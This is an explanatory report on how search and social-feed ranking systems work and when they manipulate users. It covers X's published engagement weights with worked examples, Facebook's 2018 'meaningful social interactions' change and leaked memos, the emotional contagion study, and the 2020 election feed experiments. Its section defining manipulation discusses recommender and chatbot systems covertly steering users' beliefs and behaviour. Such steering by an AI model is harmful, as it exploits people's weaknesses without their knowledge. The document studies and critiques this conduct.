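# Manipulation through ranking and recommendation in search engines and social feeds

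## How feeds and search engines rank, and what counts as manipulation

Search engines and social networks hold far more material than any user could look through, so they use *ranking systems*, software that orders items such as posts, videos, web pages or products for a particular user or query. Examples include Google's web search and the software behind the home pages of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. A ranking system that picks items for someone who has not searched for anything is a *recommender system*.

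Most large platforms tune their recommender systems for *engagement*, meaning the measured reactions to an item (clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time). *Engagement-based ranking* orders items by how much the system predicts a particular user will react to them. The older alternative, the *chronological feed*, lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that engagement-based ranking keeps users coming back more than a chronological feed does, which gives platforms a commercial reason to prefer it.

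Critics use "manipulation" to describe very different conduct by or on search engines and social feeds. A ranking formula may reward anger even though nobody planned it. A company may rank its own products or its owner's opinions higher. Spammers and political campaigns may exploit the ranking software from outside. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how ranking works.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

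X is the best feed to study because, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) points out, no other major social network has published parts of its recommendation code. The company first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Its explanation at the time, which *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes, divided the work into fetching candidate posts, ranking them with a machine-learning model, and applying rules and filters. Ranking involves both predicting and scoring, so it is easier to think of four stages.

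The system starts by gathering candidates, since scoring every post for every visitor would take far too much computation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that X published in August 2026, follows one request from start to finish. The system collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts look promising for that user. After scoring them, it keeps 50 and displays 35.

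Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile, mute the author, report the post, and so on. Twitter's 2023 model made 15 such predictions, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The August 2026 version makes about 60, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

The third stage turns all these numbers into one. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

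score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + (weightₙ × probabilityₙ)

Actions that signal displeasure, such as muting, carry negative weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called Twitter's 2023 publication of its weights the first by any major platform. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from landian.news, listed the weights after an early revision as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. These figures are out of date but make a good worked example. Suppose post A is a photograph of a puppy, post B is a jibe at a political party, and the model makes these predictions about one user.

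| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.02 | 0.2700 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1275** | | **0.3000** |

The user is two and a half times as likely to like the puppy, yet the jibe scores more than twice as high and ranks first. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a reply weighs more than four times as much as a like. Twitter's ratio in this example was 27 to 1. An earlier ratio was higher. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's social media research centre, read the first published weights as making a reply worth 27 reposts and a like worth half a repost, or 54 to 1. By August 2026 the ratio had fallen to 10 to 1, which would still have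 put B first. This can happen without anyone wanting arguments, though a study of 715 American users' feeds, reported in 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), found that replies help to push anger-provoking posts up on X.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. In August 2026 the weight was 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. People report posts very rarely, so the weight on reports has to be huge for the prediction to affect the score. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.0234 points, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like raises it. A claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes, which is a misreading because the formula doesn't count actual likes or reports.

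The software adjusts the scores as a last step. In the August 2026 code, an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from strangers keep 75%. The software also occasionally lifts a little-seen post from a small account to around the fifteenth slot, and it spreads out similar posts. These rules can change the order the weights produced. If they were applied, for illustration, to the 2023 scores above, a post B from a stranger would fall from 0.30 to 0.225 and still beat the puppy post. If it were also that stranger's third post in the feed, it would fall to about 0.098 and lose.

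### What X's move to Grok changed

X's 2023 ranker used hundreds of hand-designed features. Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes it as a sprawl that different teams built over a decade. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, says ranking has been "purely AI" since November 2025. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, published in January 2026, describes a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which xAI adapted from its Grok-1 language model. The transformer ranks posts from followed accounts and other accounts together.

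The system still uses the weighted sum, but Grok's architecture replaced the part that produces the probabilities, which makes bias harder to check for. An outsider could read hand-written features and look for one that favoured a party or a person. In a trained network, a similar preference would be spread across the model's parameters, and an outsider could not find it by reading the code. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the release would bring much clarity, partly because Grok's role in setting priorities remained unclear. The computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that the published code was a "redacted" version.

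X addressed some of this in August 2026, when it released the weights and far more of the code. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, said that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. This is an advance on 2023, when Twitter withheld its trained models, but publication still cannot prove that X uses the released version. The European Commission had already widened its inquiry into X's recommender systems in January, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

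The weights also change, so any published set is accurate only at one point in time. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by one user, Mick, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, and the weight on a like is 0.708.

X has also changed, more slowly, what it counts as a reaction. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter seemed to leave out dwelling, or pausing on a post, because optimising for it rewards trashy material that people stare at but would never share. The August 2026 code gives 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing. On paper, 30 seconds of predicted viewing therefore counts as much as a 24% predicted chance of a like. In October Musk outlined new models to predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again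 To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained how much weight these would have relative to the existing signals.

### Web search, and why position matters

Web search starts from a query. A search engine keeps an index of pages it has already collected, finds those that match the query, and scores them for relevance. The simplest signals are how often the query's words appear on a page, where they appear, and how rare they are on other pages. In the late 1990s, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added links between pages as a signal. Their method, PageRank, divides each page's importance among the pages it links to, so a link from a much-linked page counts for more than a link from an obscure one. Modern engines combine these signals with many others in ranking models, which engineers train on human ratings of how well a page answers a query and on records of what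 people clicked.

A query also provides a standard for judging results. If someone searches for a museum's opening hours, most people would agree on which results are good, and a search engine that ranks the museum's own site far down the list has done something wrong. A feed has no query to answer, so the company must choose what to aim for, and that choice can greatly change the order of posts. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked 188 users' X feeds by the values those users had selected, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

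People start at the top of a feed or a list of search results and soon stop. Researchers who model clicks often write the chance of a click as the chance that the user looks at a position times the chance that they click once they have looked. As a made-up example, suppose that 80 of every 100 users look at the first result and 10 look at the tenth, and that half of those who see a certain page in the results click on it. The same page would get 40 clicks in first place and 5 in tenth.

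The effect can also reinforce itself. A ranker that learns from clicks will treat the 40 as a sign of quality unless its engineers correct for position, so an early advantage, whether earned, bought or faked, becomes a lasting one. The drop is steeper in a feed, because X gathers a few thousand candidates and all but 35 never appear on the screen. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite work suggesting that order can also influence how people form opinions and even how they vote, a claim that needs testing case by case.

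### What counts as manipulation

Ranking influences people whatever the operator does, because something has to come first. A definition of manipulation has to separate objectionable influence from the unavoidable kind. Carroll and co-authors, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), propose four marks:

- **Incentive:** the system does better at its objective by influencing people. A recommender system, for instance, may gain from making its users more predictable.
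- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This is a test of systematic behaviour and requires no human-like mind. It sets aside effects that arise by chance.
- **Covertness:** people do not realise how the system is trying to change what they believe, want or do.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves them worse off.

The philosophical account that writers on technology use most is narrower. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, in which someone deliberately and covertly steers another person's decisions, typically by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. This distinguishes it from persuasion, which is open, and from coercion, whose victims know what is happening to them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a version of this idea to chatbots,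 defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. But hiddenness is an imperfect test, since many people know why an app keeps showing them arguments and still keep scrolling. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts hiddenness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

The two accounts disagree about hard cases, such as a feed that turns hostile although nobody at the company wanted it to. Suppose the engineers gave replies a large weight because replies looked like conversation, the model learned from past data that insults draw replies, and insults moved up the feed.

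The model has an incentive to show insults, which is different from an incentive to change the person reading them. A model that predicts only the next reaction does not score higher by making its user angrier next month, though one that optimises over months of use might. Whether the feed meets the test of intent depends on how much planning that test requires. The ranker systematically calculates which posts will raise the score, but the calculation need not represent the user's temper as a means to an end. The feed is partly covert, because X's users can look up the weights but hardly any of them could explain why a given insult appears third on their screen. Whether it harms users has to be settled by evidence, since some people enjoy hostile arguments. By the four marks, the feed is manipulative to a degree, and more so the further ahead the model optimises.

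Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account more clearly implies that the feed is not manipulative, because nobody set out to steer anyone, though it may still be harmful or negligent. That answer seems to hold only while the company doesn't know about the hostility. Once its analysts have measured it and its managers keep the ranking weights because traffic is up, somebody is choosing the influence, and most users still cannot see it. The dispute is then about what the operator knew and when, rather than about the software.

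### Three situations

The cases in the rest of the literature fall into three situations, which differ in who does the steering.

In the first case, *the operator optimises for engagement*, as with the hostile feed. The operator wants attention and is more or less indifferent to what attracts it, so any harm is a by-product, and the dispute is over intent.

In the second, *the operator tilts the ranking for its own ends*, commercial or political. The tilt is hard to establish, but once someone has established it, the intent is seldom in doubt. In a mild example, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Twitter advertised priority for subscribers' replies but, as Narayanan noticed, did not mention the boost for their ordinary posts. He also cautioned that doubling a score does not double the number of people who see a post. The gain in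 reach could have been smaller or larger, and only Twitter could know which.

In the third, *outsiders game the ranking*. They study what the system rewards and manufacture it with fake accounts, purchased links, or posts that beg for replies. The operator is partly a victim, though it chose the signals that outsiders exploit. Publishing the weights may help outsiders game the system. Narayanan raised this risk in 2023 but did not think it was a good argument for secrecy. X has been building defences. By Mick's reading, it now labels posts that beg for replies, and the label is meant to remove the points they would get for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the penalty is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

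These situations overlap in practice and can look identical from outside. A campaign that games a feed succeeds because the feed rewards engagement, and a platform owner with a large following may benefit from ordinary optimisation without changing any ranking weights.

### Audits and experiments

Researchers study ranking systems in two main ways. An *algorithm audit* tests a system from outside by recording what it shows under controlled conditions. A team might open forty new accounts, have half follow left-wing politicians and half follow right-wing ones, and log the first hundred posts each account receives. The team can then calculate *amplification*, which is how much more often a kind of content appears under the ranking system than under a stated comparison, usually the chronological feed. The choice of comparison matters because the same feed can amplify a party relative to one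 baseline but not another. Dummy accounts have no opinions to change, so this kind of audit measures only exposure. Recording real users' feeds, as in the study of 715 people on X, shows more accurately what people see, but the users' own past behaviour has partly shaped those feeds.

To measure a feed's effect on people, researchers can run a randomised experiment. They assign volunteers to different feeds by lot and later compare the groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the assignment. In a trial with nearly 5,000 X users, switching on the algorithmic "For You" feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Many such studies report an *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not every participant complied. This guards against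 bias from dropouts but understates the effect on people who use the feed. If a new feed moves its users by four points and half the group never uses it, the intention-to-treat effect is two points.

Experiments also have limits. A trial that changes the feeds of only a few thousand people doesn't capture what would happen if politicians and publishers adapted their posts to the new ranking. It can also show that a feed changed people's opinions without showing which posts changed them or whether anyone at the company intended it. Audits don't reveal intent either, so proof of it usually has to come from internal documents or from people who were present when the decisions were made.

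## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the 2020 election experiments

Outsiders have both internal documents and large randomised experiments as evidence about Facebook. Staff memos from 2018 to 2020 describe a ranking change that rewarded anger and pushed political parties towards attacks. In experiments during the 2020 US election, altering people's feeds for three months had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Both findings can be right, because the experiments could not detect much of what the memos describe.

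### The emotional contagion study

Facebook had been experimenting on users' feeds for years before its 2018 ranking change. For one week in January 2012, it withheld some emotional posts from users' feeds to test whether moods spread through friends' posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. Kramer worked at Facebook and Hancock at Cornell University.

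The experiment involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time they loaded the feed, Facebook hid each post of the targeted type with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For two control groups, it hid similar numbers of posts at random.

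When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Withholding negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. The largest of these shifts was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average). Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that the effects still mattered because, at Facebook's size, even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

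It is less clear whether anyone's mood changed, because a user might write fewer cheerful words to match the tone of friends without feeling any worse. The researchers argued that copying could not explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words, but these crossover effects were the weakest in the study. A larger, incidental effect was that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words altogether, so a company that wants its users to keep posting has a reason to show them emotional material.

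The public argument was about consent. The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they signed up. Cornell's ethics board had decided the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended publishing the study and accepted that US rules on human research did not bind a private company. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Judged by the criteria for manipulation that Carroll and co-authors propose, the experiment was deliberate and covert, and any harm to the average user was tiny.

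### Meaningful social interactions

In 2017 Facebook had a commercial problem because users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. In January 2018 the head of Facebook's main feed, the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family, and show less from publishers and businesses. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site.

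The commercial motive became public in 2021 through documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US regulators and Congress. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The well-being argument also appears in internal training material, so it was probably more than a pretext.

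Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It was a points total, and the company arranged the feed to bring in as many points as possible. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
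| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same values except for event invitations, where they give 5 points for an ordinary reply and 30 for a significant one. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they merely belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The formula ignored what a comment said, so a stranger's six-word comment earned 9 points whether it was an insult or a compliment, while a stranger's like earned 0.3.

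Staff built the first version in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to estimate which kinds made people post more. Respondents cared more about who was responding than about the type of response, which led to the closeness multipliers. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, but Facebook still gave a reshare with a few words of text the full 30 points. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey seemed limited, since nothing in the document indicated that Facebook had asked people about the content of posts or comments.

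The change worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence on time spent is contradictory. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note seen by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the gains.

### What staff and political parties noticed

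In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti was not a neutral source, since his business depended on Facebook traffic. But a Facebook researcher checked that November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

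Other data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, because misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers described what European political parties had told them about the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

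These accounts come from the parties, which have an interest in blaming Facebook for their attacks. Spain was also in conflict over Catalan independence, which would have made its politics nastier under any ranking. Still, it is unflattering for a party to tell Facebook's staff that its campaign is now mostly negative, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. The incentive also follows from the formula, which gave a comment 30 points whether the commenter was pleased or furious.

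Facebook's integrity teams, whose job was to limit harmful content, proposed remedies that included weakening a component called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In tests, this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts about civic affairs and health. Anna Stepanov, who led one of the teams, proposed going further. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

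### The price of an angry reaction

The weight on the "angry" emoji has the best-documented history. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced it through the leaked documents for The Washington Post. From 2017 the ranking software counted every reaction emoji as five likes, although Facebook told the press that reactions counted only "a little" more than likes. Staff suspected early on that this would favour controversial posts. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, which would have led the software to show them more such posts.

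In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to four. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed making the angry reaction worth no more than a like, or nothing at all. Managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because, as one employee later wrote, they were cautious about treating some emotions as worth less than others. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 and then, in September, set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Public relations played some part in this. Metz quotes a July 2020 planning document in which staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend outside the company.

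After Facebook cut the angry reaction's ranking weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Facebook had little engagement to lose by ignoring the reaction, which was the least used of the emojis, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes. Nieman Lab (2021) concluded that there had been no trade-off. That is true of the angry reaction, but comments and reshares carried far more weight, and Zuckerberg had expected that reducing their weight would lower engagement.

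Facebook's scoring system could also make its safeguards ineffective. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which would still leave a billion-point post at the top of the feed.

Facebook disputed the journalists' account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice-president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that Facebook ignores inconvenient research. He accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and said that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. But his examples concerned vaccines and well-being, and he did not discuss the MSI weights. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had already counted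 likes, comments and shares. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out to the Journal that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Stone's point is sound, but he is rebutting a larger charge than the documents support. The documents are good evidence that the ranking rewarded hostile posts and that Facebook knew this by 2019 at the latest. Nothing in them suggests that anyone at the company wanted users to be angry, and they cannot establish how much the ranking changed what Americans thought of one another.

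### Three feeds in the 2020 election

Facebook let outside academics study that last question. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study brought together university researchers and staff of the company, now called Meta. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the academics took no payment, registered their analysis plan before they had the data, and controlled the final text, and that Meta could not block publication.

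Three of the experiments altered the feeds of consenting American adults from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included election day on 3 November. Researchers surveyed the volunteers before and during the experiments. Among other things, they measured *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, which is often measured on a 100-point scale.

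In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed and left the rest with the default ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, opinions on issues or political knowledge.

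**No reshares.** An experiment by largely the same team, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed reshares from a random group's Facebook feeds for the three months. Facebook's own staff had previously found that reshares spread misinformation. Users without them saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news afterward, presumably because reshares had brought them accurate reports as well as false ones. The study detected no effect on their beliefs or opinions.

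**Fewer like-minded sources**

To test the idea that Facebook traps people in echo chambers, Nyhan and colleagues first measured what American users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from the opposing side. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, and about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics.

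In the experiment, researchers had the ranking software demote posts from like-minded sources as strongly as it could without nearly emptying some people's feeds. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources averaged 53.7% of views in the control group and 36.2% in the treatment group. Most of the freed space went to politically neutral sources, and the opposing side's share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Exposure to sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught posting misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of views, and uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81%. Time on Facebook did not change significantly. But users reacted more often to each like-minded post they still saw, which partly counteracted the new ranking.

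The researchers found no measurable change in any of the eight political attitudes they had named in advance, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They also found no significant effect on these attitudes in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less skill online.

### The emergency measures

Facebook's ordinary ranking was supposed to be the constant baseline in the chronological-feed experiment, but it changed during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, designed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

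Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links shared on Facebook, along with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets, to calculate what fraction of news views went to untrustworthy outlets. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, this fraction was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They therefore suspect that much of the apparent benefit of Facebook's algorithm came from emergency measures that the company later withdrew.

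By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain about half of the difference that Guess and colleagues found between the two feeds. The algorithmic feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 items for every 100. If the measures had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, still 22% less than the chronological feed. This probably overstates the measures' effect, because the drop began 40 days into the 90-day experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge.

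Courthouse News reported that *Science* published a letter of reply from Guess and colleagues with the criticism. Their original paper had already acknowledged that comparing the existing ranking with a different alternative might have changed the results. This caveat is fair but does not fully answer the objection, which concerns the existing ranking itself. Readers of the 2023 paper could not have known that the baseline was an unusually strict version of Facebook's feed.

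Bagchi and colleagues also see a general weakness in such partnerships. Only the academics register their plans in advance, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed until the study ended. They do not allege that Meta did this in 2020, when the election gave it another reason to change its feed.

The critique matters less directly for political attitudes. In the reshares and like-minded experiments, both the treatment and the control group had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures presumably applied to both and the comparison stayed fair. However, both groups saw a calmer feed than the one that had alarmed staff in 2018 and 2019. The experiments did not test the 2018 formula, because Facebook had weakened downstream MSI for civic posts in spring 2020 and set the angry reaction's weight to zero at about the time the experiments began.

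### What three months can show

Nyhan and colleagues' null results rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight attitudes, and their test of affective polarization could detect a shift of 0.019. If seeing fewer like-minded posts substantially reduced partisan hostility within weeks, the experiment would have detected it. Switching to a chronological feed for a few months probably won't make a user less partisan either.

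An experiment of this size and length could entirely miss an effect that builds slowly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of affective polarization in the United States at an average of 0.6 points a year on the 100-point scale. Even if Facebook's ranking caused all of that growth, which is implausible, and changing a user's feed stopped it, the treatment group would be only 0.15 points less polarized than the control group after three months. That difference would reach 0.019 standard deviations only if the standard deviation of people's scores were about 8 points or less, and scores vary far more than that.

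Changing the feed also does not undo the effects of past exposure. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and by 2020 the ranking had already influenced which pages they followed, which groups they joined and perhaps what they believed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching a ranked feed on changed opinions, but switching it off did not. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. They also note that they only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

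The chronological feed is also an odd stand-in for a feed without manipulation. People join groups and follow pages expecting ranking to hide most of the posts. As a commentary in Tech Policy Press argued, a newest-first feed restores those posts and does not penalize accounts that post constantly. The treatment group also spent less time on the platforms, so the experiment changed both what people saw and how much. If more untrustworthy content made users more hostile and less time on Facebook made them less so, the two effects could have cancelled out. We therefore cannot conclude from the null result whether a better-designed ranking would reduce polarization.

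The largest limitation comes from comparing individuals on the same platform, because anything that affects both groups equally doesn't show up in the comparison. If Facebook's ranking had led politicians to write harsher posts, and reading those posts had widened everyone's gap in warmth by five points, both groups would be five points more polarized and the measured effect would be zero. Participants with a chronological feed can also be influenced by friends who still use the ranked one. For such reasons, Stray and colleagues expect changing the ranking across a whole platform to have larger effects than changing it for scattered volunteers.

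This also reconciles the memos with the experiments. The Polish party said it had changed what it posted because of the ranking, and those posts went out to all its followers. To measure that kind of influence, Facebook would have to change the ranking for whole countries or largely separate communities, keep it unchanged in comparable ones, and wait long enough for politicians and publishers to adapt.

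## X and what engagement-based ranking puts in front of people

The Facebook experiments tested whether a different feed changes people's opinions. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers have looked more closely at which posts engagement-based ranking selects in the first place. Three audits compared the ranked feed with the chronological one, using data from 2020, 2023 and 2024. The oldest concerns political parties, and the later two concern whether users want or value the selected posts.

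### Twitter's control group

When Twitter began ranking its home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with the chronological version. By 2020 that group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, a team mostly from Twitter, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to check whether ranking helped some parties more than others.

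They took posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020, and counted how many users in each group saw them. An amplification of 0% means a party's posts reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means they reached twice the share in the group with ranked feeds. All the major parties gained, but in six countries the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

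The researchers found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and both politicians in a party reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed. Ranking then doubles every politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians both gain the same 100 new people, the party's reach also doubles. If the other party's politicians each gain a different 100, its reach triples, even though its politicians gained no more reach individually than the first party's did.

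Huszár and colleagues did not identify a cause, but suggested that parties may use Twitter differently, which would give a ranker that learns from reactions different material from each party. The pattern predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company by two years, so his preferences cannot explain it. The true effect of ranking was probably larger than these figures, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts shared by people with the ranked feed.

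The results for American news were weaker. Under one set of media ratings, ranking amplified strongly partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones. Another set of ratings produced somewhat different results, mainly because it classed more left-leaning outlets as neutral.

### Anger and unwanted politics

A post's reach doesn't show whether readers welcome it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, put that question to 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed.

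Participants then judged all of these posts, about twenty each, in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, rated how the post made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how it left them feeling about each side. The team had preregistered its hypotheses and analysis plan.

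The table gives the main differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that the ranked feed scored higher than the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
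| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The anger in political posts therefore stands out, and most of the other differences are small. Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked feed, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave readers happier and calmer, since a company wants its users to come back.

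The last two rows matter most for the argument about engagement. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when they use the ranked feed. Yet users liked its overall selection only slightly better than the newest posts from accounts they followed, and they liked its political selection less.

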